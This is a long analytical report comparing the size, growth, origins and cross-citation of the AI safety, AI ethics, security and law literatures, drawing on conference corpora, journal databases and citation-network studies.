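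Most of the growth in safety is very recent. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023 and 4.0% in 2024. A similar classification of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019 gives nearly the same curve: 0.3% in 2019, 1.5% in 2023, 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025. The share for 2026 is 8.3%, before counting NeurIPS. The match gives some support to these figures, but the two classifications are not fully independent, because both used a DeepSeek language model to sort papers into four similar classes by title and abstract. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026), which covers more than 100,000 papers from over 20 conferences, also found the steepest growth in safety and robustness topics.

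Broad categories can hide this change. *Responsible AI* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), counted 992 papers on responsible AI at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 28.8%. The category covers fairness, privacy, security and safety. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences grew by 35% in the same year, so if the conferences Stanford counted grew at a similar rate, the share of responsible AI papers fell slightly while the share of safety papers more than doubled.

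### How far to trust the labels

Silva and Oduro used language models to sort the papers in two passes. In the first, an inexpensive model assigned each paper to one of four classes: ethics, safety, the reliability and explanation of narrow or deployed models, or general machine learning. They instructed it to choose ethics or safety when in doubt, because the second pass could remove wrongly included papers but not recover discarded ones. This pass kept 8,374 papers. In the second, a variant of the same model, with a much longer prompt, rated how central ethics or safety was to each paper. Silva and Oduro dropped papers in which it was only a side note, leaving 4,226 on ethics and 2,182 on safety.

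They then had Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both passes on samples. The two models agreed well on which papers to keep in the first pass (kappa 0.89) and on the four classes (0.85), but less on whether a paper's concern was central enough to count. Raw agreement on that question was 85%, but kappa was only 0.46 because most papers passed, making chance agreement about 72%. Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79.

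One of the two authors also read the papers on which the models disagreed, and sided with the study's label in 96 of 131 cases. The author agreed with only 12 of 30 labels from the first pass, where all 18 errors were papers that the model should have dropped, but with 29 of 34 from the second. This check relies on a single human judge and cannot catch a mistake that both models made.

Labelling errors on this scale could not produce a 38-fold increase, but they could easily reverse safety's lead over ethics in 2025, which is only 69 papers. They are much less likely to reverse the lead at the seven machine learning and language-processing conferences, where safety had 1,255 papers and ethics had 836.

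The definition has a larger effect than the errors. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 papers in their corpus with papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled, and compared the labels:

| Roytburg and Miller's label | Papers | Ethics | Safety | Reliability | General machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 2,091 | 81.1% | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% |
| Safety | 1,882 | 9.6% | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% |
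| Explainability | 344 | 18.3% | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% |

The last four columns show where Silva and Oduro's first pass put the same papers. The two studies largely agree about ethics, but barely a quarter of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers count as safety in Silva and Oduro's study. Silva and Oduro attribute this to Roytburg and Miller's broader definition, which includes robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, and to papers that use safety words in another sense. The second explanation is plausible, since the safety keywords include "testing" and "validation".

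The percentages in the table also imply that only about 680 of the matched papers are safety papers by Silva and Oduro's labels, whereas their first pass found 3,172. Part of the difference comes from the 2025 editions of NeurIPS and ICML, which Roytburg and Miller did not include. But their keyword search probably also missed many papers that a language model would classify as safety research.

Roytburg and Miller checked their method in two steps. On 225 papers that they had labelled by hand, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but had false-positive rates of 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore added a language model as a second filter, and two people reviewed 120 of its decisions. Roytburg and Miller report a kappa of 0.925 for the agreement between the two, but 0.925 is exactly 111 divided by 120, so it looks like raw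 agreement. About half the papers passed the filter, which would make kappa roughly 0.85. That is still high, but it measures only agreement on which papers belonged in the corpus. The safety and ethics labels came from the keywords, which did less well in the first check.

The resulting totals, 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed ones, suggest two literatures of about equal size. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's groups are also nearly equal, at 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers, but these counts don't estimate the size of each literature, because the ethics group is every paper from two ethics conferences and the safety group comes from an earlier review and the publications of 35 laboratories and individual researchers.

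### Where each literature appears

Only 63 of the 2,182 confirmed safety papers appeared at the three ethics conferences, which are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a smaller conference on equity and access in algorithms. Most ethics papers also appear elsewhere, and that share is growing. The three conferences published 40% of all ethics papers in 2020–2022 and 32% in 2023–2025, even though FAccT and AIES roughly tripled in size. Silva and Oduro conclude that ethics researchers did not retreat into their own venues while safety researchers took over the large ones.

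Almost half of the papers labelled as ethics at NeurIPS and ICML concern privacy, whereas those at FAccT and AIES are spread across privacy, governance, participation and accountability. A safety researcher at NeurIPS is therefore more likely to come across a method for protecting training data than a study of who can challenge an automated decision. Sharing a venue brings safety researchers closer to one technical part of ethics, but perhaps hardly any closer to the rest.

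### Ethics in the journal databases

Conference counts also miss most of what scholars publish about AI ethics. In *Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society*, Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues (2026) searched Web of Science and Scopus, the two main commercial indexes of scholarly journals, for English-language articles and reviews that mention AI together with ethics, morality or social effects. They found 10,500 in Web of Science and 9,860 in Scopus, and many articles are presumably in both.

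| Year | Web of Science | Scopus |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 652 | 617 |
| 2021 | 1,086 | 900 |
| 2022 | 1,323 | 1,174 |
| 2023 | 2,063 | 1,947 |
| 2024 | 4,296 | 4,254 |

Output rose more than sixfold from 2020 to 2024, an average of about 60% a year in both databases, and doubled in 2024 alone. Tararina and colleagues report annual growth rates of 10.6% and 9.4%, which are far too low because they end with partial figures for 2025, from a search on 9 March that year.

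This body of work is very different from Silva and Oduro's 4,226 ethics papers. The search kept only journal articles and reviews, so it would have left out nearly everything in the proceedings of FAccT, AIES and NeurIPS. Its most frequent source is the journal *AI & Society*, with 388 articles in Web of Science. Ethics appears to have kept a steady share of the conference literature while safety has surged, but it has grown very fast in the journals. The finding that safety has overtaken ethics therefore holds for a set of computer science conferences and cannot be extended to scholarship in general.

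The journal totals are almost certainly too high as a count of AI ethics articles, though. The third most frequent source in Web of Science is *BMJ Open*, a general medical journal, with 183 articles. Its study protocols usually have an abstract section headed "Ethics and dissemination", so a plan for a clinical trial of an AI tool could match the search without discussing AI ethics. Another 31 articles come from a remote sensing journal. Narrower searches find far fewer publications. *Mapping Trustworthiness in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Web of Science for work on language models or generative AI that mentions trust or ethics, and kept 2,006 publications.

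For AI security, ETO's *adversarial machine learning* page implies about 33,000 articles from 2019 to 2024. Some of these are also in ETO's safety count, so the two counts cannot be added together. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI law.

### What the databases miss

Each source leaves out a different kind of work, which affects some of the four literatures more than others. Conference counts understate safety the most, because so much safety work appears on forums or in company reports. Silva and Oduro excluded preprints, journals, workshops, industry reports and the conferences' "datasets and benchmarks" tracks, where researchers might well publish tests of dangerous behaviour. They found just two papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely when it may be working against its users. That count reflects what the main tracks accepted more than how many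 people work on the subject.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints because these have not passed peer review, many appear again later as conference papers, and finding all the relevant ones would require following links from known papers, which would shape the network they wanted to measure. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh included preprints because new safety work often appears in that form. They drew them from a list of laboratories and researchers named in earlier surveys, which would favour established groups.

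Ethics and law are also undercounted for other reasons. Both fields publish books and chapters, which the conference corpora exclude and which Tararina and colleagues' filter removed. Web of Science and Scopus cover American law reviews unevenly, and legal scholars usually find them through specialist databases such as HeinOnline. A search of the general indexes would therefore understate the size of the AI law literature even with perfect keywords.

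According to ETO's *Documentation*, the Almanac covers only articles with an English title or abstract, partly because Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publication data hard to obtain. Tararina and colleagues also kept only English-language work. The Almanac omits research that companies and armed forces never release.

These omissions also affect growth rates. If safety researchers who once posted on forums now submit to NeurIPS, the conference count rises even when the amount of research stays the same. Some of the increase since 2023 probably reflects such moves, but the share is unknown because nobody seems to have made a combined count of forum posts, preprints and conference papers with duplicates removed.

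### Size, age and the chance of citation

Measures of citation between the literatures depend on which count is used. Suppose ethics papers send 10% of their safety-or-ethics references to safety. Safety makes up 34% of the two literatures combined in Silva and Oduro's corpus, which gives a cross-citation ratio of 0.29 (10% divided by 34%). In Roytburg and Miller's corpus, leaving out the mixed papers, safety makes up 49%, and the same citations give a ratio of 0.20.

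By Silva and Oduro's labels, safety's share of each year's safety and ethics papers also rose, from about 10% in 2020 to 51% in 2025. The ten conferences they studied accepted only 160 safety papers from 2020 to 2022, so an ethics researcher writing in early 2023 had few recent safety papers from those venues to cite.

The safety papers are also much newer. About 59% of them appeared in 2025 and 85% in 2024 or 2025, whereas 29% of the ethics papers appeared in 2025. Papers take time to be cited, so a study that didn't account for this delay would make safety look neglected.

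## Did the four literatures ever form one field?

The four literatures have diverged only if they were once closer. No citation count covers all four in their early years, so the evidence comes mostly from studies of how other fields formed, the founding works of the four literatures, and a citation map that covers safety and part of security up to 2021.

### How new fields form

Frickel and Gross (2005) argue in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* that new fields often begin much as social movements do. They define a scientific or intellectual movement as an organised effort to change how people in a discipline think, against resistance from others in it. Movements are more likely to appear when respected scholars are unhappy with the dominant ideas. They are more likely to succeed when members can get money, jobs and prestige, have places to meet potential recruits,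 and present their ideas in terms that others already care about.

In *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, an interview with Frickel, Muehlhauser (2014) noted that these propositions are a starting point drawn from case studies. Muehlhauser was running the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) at the time, one of the first organisations devoted to AI safety, so at least one person trying to build that field knew the theory. By Frickel and Gross's definition, four groups with different complaints, recruits and meeting places are four movements, even if they all worry about the same technology.

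Co-authorship also changes as a field forms. *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks* (Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur, 2009) traced co-authorship in eight fields from their beginnings. At first, researchers worked in small groups that had no authors in common. As a field developed, shared co-authors linked most of the groups into one large network, known as a giant component.

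The project report behind that article, by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, describes the change with a formula. If a field has N authors and E co-author links, then

E = A × N^α

where A and α are constants that differ between fields. The average author has 2E/N links, a number that grows in proportion to N^(α−1). When α is 1.38, as in research on cosmological inflation, doubling the number of authors gives each of them about 30% more co-authors. When α is 1, the average stays the same however large the field becomes. The table combines figures from the report with later ones by Bettencourt and Kaiser (2015), in *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition*.

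| Field | Papers | Authors | α | Authors when most groups joined up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 5,135 | 3,410 | 1.38 | 114 |
| Quantum computing | 8,946 | 7,518 | 1.22 | 171 |
| Nanotechnology | 521,075 | 333,990 | 1.36 | 1,460 |
| Sustainability science | 20,455 | 36,984 | 1.27 | 6,285 |
| Cold fusion | 871 | 1,637 | 0.99 | never |

Cold fusion researchers shared a goal but never had a solid result to build on, and they kept publishing in small, disconnected teams. Quantum computing research was similarly scattered until the mid-1990s, when it acquired a common conceptual framework. Research on H5N1 bird flu was driven more by public alarm than by any new idea, and its co-authorship network hardly became denser as it grew. Bettencourt and Kaiser infer that shared concepts and techniques bring a field together. On this evidence, a shared goal of preventing harm from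 AI is not enough to make the four literatures one field.

A connected network doesn't prove that a single field exists. Bettencourt and Kaiser point to evidence that the whole body of American patents can form a similarly connected network. A scattered network doesn't prove that there is no field, either. In *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, Citron and Way (2018) used a program to sort 189,000 physics preprints into 50 topics by their wording, then looked at who had written together. Co-authors formed a dense network in 22 topics, a loose, tree-like one in 17, and little or no network in nine.

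Missing papers explained some of those failures. Ten topics, mostly experimental, formed large networks when Citron and Way switched to Web of Science, which covers experimental physics better than the preprints do. A corpus of AI conference papers similarly leaves out forum posts and law reviews. Some networks also formed much later or not at all when Citron and Way let links between collaborators expire after two or five years instead of treating them as permanent.

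The test is particularly unsuited to law. Bettencourt and Kaiser suggest that postdoctoral researchers connect distant groups by moving between institutions every few years. Law has few postdoctoral posts, so even a close-knit legal literature could look scattered.

Two groups can also exchange many ideas without becoming one field. In *Trading Zone*, the historian Peter Galison argues that science is disunified and stronger for it. Experimental and theoretical physicists have their own conferences and journals, and he explains that they communicate through simplified languages, like the pidgins that develop between traders with no common tongue. At the American radar laboratory of the Second World War, the physicists supplied most of the vocabulary and the engineers most of the rules for combining it. By Galison's account, this pidgin had become a field of its own, microwave physics, by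 the end of the war. A few shared terms and methods between safety and security researchers might therefore be the start of a merger, or might simply help them exchange ideas.

### A measured case: sustainability science

Sustainability science is probably the closest parallel for which figures exist, because it also formed around a problem shared by many disciplines. Luís Bettencourt and Jasleen Kaur studied about 20,000 papers published from 1974 to 2010. Social science accounted for 34% of the output, biology for 23.3% and engineering for 21.6%, according to the university news release *After 25 years, sustainability is a growing science that's here to stay* (2011). The number of authors doubled every 8.3 years. Bettencourt and Kaur concluded that the field had become cohesive over the previous decade, with most authors in the same large collaboration network.

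It needed 6,285 authors to reach that point, more than any other field Bettencourt and Kaiser examined. Roytburg and Miller's corpus of safety and ethics papers has 20,690 authors, more than three times as many, so a shortage of authors would not explain any separation between those two literatures.

Specialists in sustainability were less convinced that a single field existed. Hurt, Harley and Clark (2020), in *Research Programs That Have Shaped Sustainability Science*, called the claim that it had unified around 2000 "somewhat premature". Many of the field's research programmes were still fairly isolated and only beginning to use each other's insights. They also objected to how earlier studies had chosen papers, and instead wrote a separate search for each research programme, adjusting it until less than 10% of the results were irrelevant. A search for variants of the word "sustainable"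 would have missed about a third of the relevant works they found.

A field can be both connected and divided, because a chain of co-authors may link most of its members while whole research programmes ignore each other's ideas. For AI, the result also depends on which papers are included. A corpus built from people who already call their work "AI safety" is likely to make the safety literature look more united, and more separate from its neighbours, than one that includes people doing similar work under another name.

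### Four starting points

The idea that machines might escape human control is older than any of the four literatures. It appears in a 1960 essay by Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. For decades it stayed in essays and popular books. In 2005, Oxford University opened the Future of Humanity Institute, directed by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The same year, a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) covered "machine ethics", the study of how to build moral reasoning into machines. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, and a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 brought its concerns to a wider group of AI researchers. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned some of those concerns into research questions.

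AI security research began with spam filtering. In 2004, Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues modelled the contest between a spam filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. Two years later, Marco Barreno and colleagues published *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at a computer security conference. Most machine learning researchers noticed the problem only after Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed in 2014 that tiny changes to a photograph could make a neural network mislabel it, in one case calling a school bus an ostrich.

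Fairness research grew partly out of earlier work on values in computing, such as Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper *Bias in Computer Systems*. A workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning first met in 2014. FAccT, under an earlier name, and AIES both held their first conferences in February 2018.

Legal scholars had the earliest specialist outlet, the journal now called *Computer Law & Security Review*, which dates from 1985. In a 1992 law review article, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI could be a legal person. Legal scholars also had legislation to discuss once the European Union's 1995 data protection directive restricted decisions based solely on automated processing, about twenty years before the first fairness workshop.

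The four literatures had some contact from the start. Fairness and law were closest, since Solon Barocas helped to found the 2014 workshop and co-wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact* for a law review. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky opened a 2014 handbook chapter on the ethics of AI with the example of a bank whose software may be rejecting mortgage applicants because of race, and went on to discuss superintelligence. *Concrete Problems* listed privacy, fairness and security as neighbouring topics. These examples show some familiarity across the fields, but they all come from a few authors.

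Several of the founding works appeared within a few years of each other, and a common cause is a simpler explanation for this than a split from a common source. Neural networks began to work well in the early 2010s, and people from several disciplines reacted at about the same time. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Frickel wondered whether new fields come in waves, with one movement feeding the next, as protest movements did in the 1960s. Social psychology and criminology emerged in the 1930s, and women's studies and African American studies in the 1970s. Frickel had no systematic data on this yet, but emerging in the same decade does not mean that criminology diverged from social psychology.

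### How the safety community formed

Ahmed and colleagues, cited in Tech Policy Press, describe the AI safety community as a merger of people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources), the very long-term future, and risks to human survival. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning one with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge.

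Ahmed and colleagues examined four practices that hold the AI safety community together. Web forums and career advice bring people in, and many of them go on to jobs at technology companies or policy organisations. Members use forecasts of how AI will develop to judge which problems are urgent. Research papers turn moral concerns into technical questions, and prize competitions reward work on problems the community has chosen. Large donations, including those in 2022 from the short-lived fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, helped the community to expand.

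This account closely fits Frickel and Gross's theory. Forums, student groups and career programmes let members spend time with recruits, and *Concrete Problems* presents its ideas in terms that others already care about. Toner and Acharya describe the paper as written by AI researchers for AI researchers, to turn philosophical worries into problems those researchers could work on.

Ahmed and colleagues studied the AI safety community and did not examine parallel communities in depth, including the ethics researchers whom commentators often present as its opponents. Their evidence therefore shows how safety researchers formed a community, but not whether they had ever belonged to a larger one with ethics researchers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes researchers worried about existential risk as having built their own intellectual ecosystem, apart from academia.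 If those researchers were never part of the academic literature on ethics or law, they could hardly have broken away from it.

The philosophical founders have since become less central. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, and MIRI moved from technical research to communications and policy that year, while technical papers multiplied at the large conferences. Much of today's safety literature comes from ordinary machine learning at least as much as from the institutes that first warned of catastrophe.

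### Safety research on a citation map

The best evidence on how the early technical literature fitted together is the citation map that Toner and Acharya used. They chose three areas to look for from three documents that surveyed progress in safety research: interpretability, robustness and reward learning. Robustness research makes systems reliable when conditions change or somebody attacks them. Reward learning lets a system infer what people want from their behaviour or feedback, instead of following a goal written by a programmer.

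A keyword search and two rounds of reading left eight groups containing 15,197 papers in all. A ninth group, noticed during the search, contained more general writing on AI risk. It was described separately because fewer than half of its papers were about AI by the map's classification.

| Area | Main subject of the group | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
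| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned data, hidden backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verifying systems | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, understandable | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
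| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behaviour and feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching and correcting robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |
| Outside the search | AI risk, superintelligence and the future of AI | 1,268 | 41% |

The estimates in the last column have a margin of about ten percentage points. Two groups have two figures each because the study's main text and appendix differ.

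The number of groups is weak evidence about whether safety was one field. The same map divided more than 1.9 million papers into nearly 2,000 groups that were mostly about AI, or roughly 1,000 papers each. With groups of that size, even a closely connected field of 15,000 papers would probably have been split into about fifteen, so eight is, if anything, fewer than expected. Testing whether the groups were separate would require comparing the number of citations between them with the number expected by chance, and Toner and Acharya do not report those counts.

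The most-cited works in each area are older than *Concrete Problems*. In reward learning they date from 2000, 2004 and 2009, and all three concern learning from demonstrations or inferring goals. Toner and Acharya thought much of the work in these groups aimed to make robots more responsive to their users, and they found the area an awkward fit with "safety". In interpretability, the leading paper is a 2014 study that visualised what image-recognition networks respond to. In robustness, the leading works are two papers on adversarial examples, from 2014 and 2015. Safety researchers therefore adopted several existing lines of research and gave them a common name, which is closer to convergence than divergence, at least on the technical side.

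*Concrete Problems* was the second most-cited work in the ninth group. The most cited by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a popular book predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence within decades. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the roboticist Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) came next. *Concrete Problems*, the paper that did most to make safety a technical subject, therefore had stronger citation links to philosophy and futurism than to the research on adversarial examples or reward learning that it was meant to encourage.

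That result supports the idea of a gap between the philosophical and technical sides of safety, but the evidence is limited because the algorithm puts each paper in only one group, even if many papers in other groups cite it. The ninth group also included papers on public opinion about AI and on the philosophy of intelligence, and some of its most-cited works were cited for unrelated reasons. Many authors probably cited *Mind Children* only for "Moravec's paradox", the observation that computers find perception and movement harder than abstract reasoning.

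Ethics and law hardly appear on this part of the map because Toner and Acharya confined safety to technical research, and their keywords included "transparency" but nothing on fairness, privacy or regulation. The study can therefore show how parts of safety and security related to each other before the map was rebuilt in August 2021, but not how either related to ethics or law.

Law may have influenced interpretability research in a way that a citation count would miss. The European Union was a close second to the United States in interpretability papers, and Toner and Acharya think its 2016 privacy regulation may be part of the reason. The regulation has provisions on explaining how organisations process personal data, and lawyers have long argued about whether these apply to machine learning. Researchers may have responded to the prospect of a legal duty without citing legal scholars.

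The field has also changed since the map was made. In 2021, reward learning research was mostly about robotics, whereas developers now routinely use human feedback to train chatbots. Toner and Acharya left out a group of papers on how language models represent language because they judged only about 16% of them relevant. The inner workings of language models have since become a main subject of interpretability research.

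Later searches of the map found a broader literature. Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco took keywords for "trustworthy AI" from a risk management framework published by the US government's standards agency, then looked for groups in which at least a quarter of the articles matched. They found 18 such groups, with 29,858 articles from the preceding five years, according to ETO's *Who cares about trust?*. Privacy, explainability and robustness were the most common themes, and there was considerable work on fairness and gender bias.

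A separate ETO search for prominent and fast-growing groups within "AI safety" found similar themes, including algorithmic fairness, gender bias and data poisoning. The change in definition is enough to explain why safety seemed to take in parts of ethics and security within two or three years. Toner and Acharya's keywords could not have found a group devoted to fairness, whereas ETO counts bias as a safety problem. A government framework or a research organisation can put several literatures under one heading even if none of their authors read one another's work.

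### AI research and the social sciences

Only one study, by Frank and colleagues, covers a long enough period to show links weakening, and it compares AI research as a whole with other disciplines. They found that AI papers had turned from philosophy towards mathematics and computer science. According to *evolution of AI*, a summary on co-author Iyad Rahwan's website, AI researchers have also come to rely less on psychology and cognitive science.

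In *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, Frank and colleagues suggest two reasons why social scientists' citations of AI research have not kept pace with its growth. AI researchers increasingly publish at specialised conferences instead of in journals, and a growing share of the research comes from companies. Social scientists are particularly unlikely to cite such work. The paper warns that the social effects of new systems may go unnoticed until after their release.

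*Concrete Problems* illustrates both obstacles. Most of its authors worked at Google or OpenAI, and they released it as a preprint. A sociologist who followed sociology journals would have been unlikely to come across it in 2016.

The study shows research communities moving apart, at least in one direction, since AI authors once drew on philosophy and psychology and later did so much less. It bears only indirectly on the four literatures, because it ends before most AI safety papers appeared and its categories are whole disciplines. But it suggests that the distance between safety and ethics came partly from the fields they drew on. Ethics researchers took many of their ideas from the social sciences and humanities, while technical safety researchers took most of theirs from machine learning, where researchers already made little use of work outside mathematics and computer science.

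### Is "diverged" the right word?

The four literatures do not seem to have ever formed one field. They began in different decades, with different parent disciplines and different complaints, and there is no sign that their authors ever shared concepts and techniques as members of a new field do. A few authors, such as Barocas and Bostrom, crossed between them in the 2010s, but almost any two neighbouring fields have authors like that. It is more accurate to say that safety and ethics grew up apart than that they diverged.

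The answer differs for each pair of literatures. Fairness research and legal scholarship shared researchers from the start, so they could have diverged if lawyers and computer scientists later stopped citing each other. Safety and security both included research on adversarial examples, and whether they were ever separate depends largely on which of them is credited with it. Philosophical and technical work on safety seem to have started separately and come under one name before they cited each other much.

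This judgement could still be overturned for safety and ethics if the cross-citation ratio turned out much higher for 2014 to 2018 than for recent years, since the small early overlap would then have been more important than it now appears. The early ratio would be hard to trust, though, because so few safety papers appeared at the large conferences in those years that one widely read paper could change the ratio for a whole year. Adding preprints and forum posts would help, but forum posts often have no formal reference lists.

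## Do AI safety and AI ethics papers cite each other?

Nobody appears to have calculated a cross-citation ratio for safety and ethics for any period. The nearest substitute is a study by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, revised in autumn 2026, which used a language model to judge whether each paper in its corpus refers to the other field. By the model's classifications, 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety, and 60% of safety papers never refer to ethics. Most of the others mention the other field only in passing.

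### Two scales and four modes

The corpus combines the proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018 with about as many safety papers. Of the safety papers, 383 come from the two researchers' earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*, and the rest from a list of organisations and individual researchers. The results exclude 19 papers that had no full text online. The model processed the title, abstract and full text of all the others.

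The model then scored each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales. Neither scale has a midpoint, so the model could not give uncertain cases a middle score.

| Score | Engagement with the other field | Integration of the two fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never discusses it as a field | Stays within one field's framing, or treats the other only as an opponent |
| 2 | Names or cites it in passing | Uses topics from both as technical ingredients, or merely acknowledges the other field's concerns |
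| 3 | Makes its positions, or the disputes between the fields, a major thread | Argues explicitly that the two fields' concerns are connected |
| 4 | Makes them the central topic | Builds a joint framing, method or policy proposal |

Using the other field's methods does not count as engagement, so an ethics paper about training chatbots on human feedback scores 1 on the first scale unless it discusses safety researchers' views.

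Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh treat scores of 1 and 2 as low and 3 and 4 as high. The two scales together then give four modes:

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 1.48% (26) | 0.34% (6) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 1.36% (24) | 2.71% (48) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 1.19% (21) | 2.14% (38) |

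Across both fields, 95.4% of papers are in the first row, and only 163 are in the other three rows. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field. Some ethics papers argue, for example, that worries about losing control of AI assume abilities that real systems often lack, or that talk of future extinction hides the harm AI already does. Safety papers are about twice as likely as ethics papers to be in the two modes with high integration.

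Safety papers bridge the two fields more often than ethics papers do, mostly because they mention ethics more often than ethics papers mention safety. Among papers that refer to the other field, 4.8% of ethics papers and 5.4% of safety papers are bridging, while 5.5% of ethics papers and 0.9% of safety papers are confrontational. About 84% of these ethics papers and 87% of these safety papers are still classed as disengaged.

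Publishing norms may explain part of the difference in mentions. In 2020, NeurIPS began asking authors to discuss the social effects of their work, and a sentence about bias or privacy in that discussion could count as a reference to ethics. Ethics authors have no similar reason to add a sentence about loss of control.

The names of the modes suggest more than the scores can support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as refusing or withdrawing from serious discussion, but a paper about stopping a robot arm from hitting things gets the same label as one whose author deliberately avoids the dispute. They describe radical confrontation as an effort to discredit the other side, but neither scale measures tone, so a careful rebuttal or a neutral history of the dispute could score the same as a polemic. Papers in the coexistence group must argue that the two fields' concerns are connected,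 although the name implies only mutual tolerance.

### What the engaged papers discuss

Papers that engage closely with the other field focus more on whose values AI should follow than disengaged papers do. About 31% of bridging papers, which try to work with the other field, and 31% of confrontational papers, which criticise it, deal with moral reasoning or ways of finding out what people value, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. A bridging paper might examine whose values a model ends up with under a safety method such as learning from human feedback. A confrontational paper might argue in response that people's conflicting values cannot be combined into a single target.

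Technical work is nearly absent from these exchanges. Of the disengaged papers, 20% propose ways to make models robust to unusual or hostile inputs, but none of the 59 bridging papers or the 32 confrontational ones do.

Few of the exchanges seem to be outright rejections. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had a language model record the position that each of the 163 papers takes on the risks and remedies it discusses. Of the 1,254 records, 71% were endorsements, 26% were conditional, and only 1.4% (about 17) were objections. These figures probably make the exchanges look friendlier than they are, because a paper that attacks the other field usually also endorses remedies of its own. The researchers also did not compare the records with an independent reading.

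### How reliable are the labels?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's engagement and integration scores by scoring 272 papers themselves. These were all 172 papers that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, and 100 drawn at random from the disengaged group. Agreement with the model was modest, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found the explanation justified. Kappa then rose to 0.68 for engagement and 0.62 for integration.

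The later figures are poor evidence that the model was right. A persuasive explanation can persuade someone to change a score that was correct the first time. The procedure also gave them no reason to recheck papers on which they and the model had made the same mistake. They describe the check as independent, but only the first round was.

The check could also have missed many engaged papers, because it sampled only 100 of the roughly 3,360 that the model had classed as disengaged. Even if all 100 labels were correct, an error rate of up to about 3% in the whole group would be plausible, which would mean about 100 overlooked papers, compared with 163 found. The disengaged share would still be about 92.5%, so the main result is fairly reliable. The comparisons among the rare modes are much less reliable. If four of the 38 safety papers in the bridging group belonged elsewhere, the difference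 between safety and ethics in that mode would no longer be statistically significant. The gap in confrontation, 26 papers against 6, would remain significant with errors of that size.

The kappas do not cover the yes-or-no question behind the 75% and 60% figures, and some of the answers to it look wrong. The published percentages imply that at least two of the 26 confrontational ethics papers are marked "no", although a paper can hardly confront a field without referring to it. This could have happened if the researchers moved papers between modes after reviewing the scores but did not update their answers to this question.

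The question is also very broad. The instructions define ethics to include fairness, privacy, accountability and transparency, and tell the model to answer "yes" if a paper refers to "the other field or its literature at all". A safety paper that uses the phrase "AI ethics" once might therefore get the same answer as one that cites twenty studies of discrimination.

That makes it impossible to calculate a citation rate from these answers. Suppose safety papers list 50 references each. If the 40% that refer to ethics each cite one ethics paper, 0.8% of safety papers' references are to ethics papers. If each cites ten, the share is 8%. The model's answers would be the same in both cases.

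### How much reference should one expect?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh have no baseline to compare a figure of 60% or 75% with, though it seems high. Much safety research has little reason to mention ethics. *AI Safety for Everyone* found that a large part of it resembles traditional safety engineering, which emphasises stability, constraints and predictable behaviour. An engineer who proves that a controller stays within its limits would not normally cite work on hiring discrimination. Silva and Oduro found that only 8 of their 2,182 safety papers mention race, which fits the low rate of reference to ethics but may also help to explain it.

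Other fields can be inward-looking without a public feud. *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (2023) examined citations to papers published from 2010 to 2020 at three leading conferences on human–computer interaction (HCI). Other fields cited the more recent papers less. The pattern held when only citations from the first five years after publication were counted, which removes the advantage older papers have from longer exposure. Growth of the field's main conferences could account for some of the trend.

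A better test would be to ask the same model the same yes-or-no question about safety and another neighbouring field, such as human–computer interaction.

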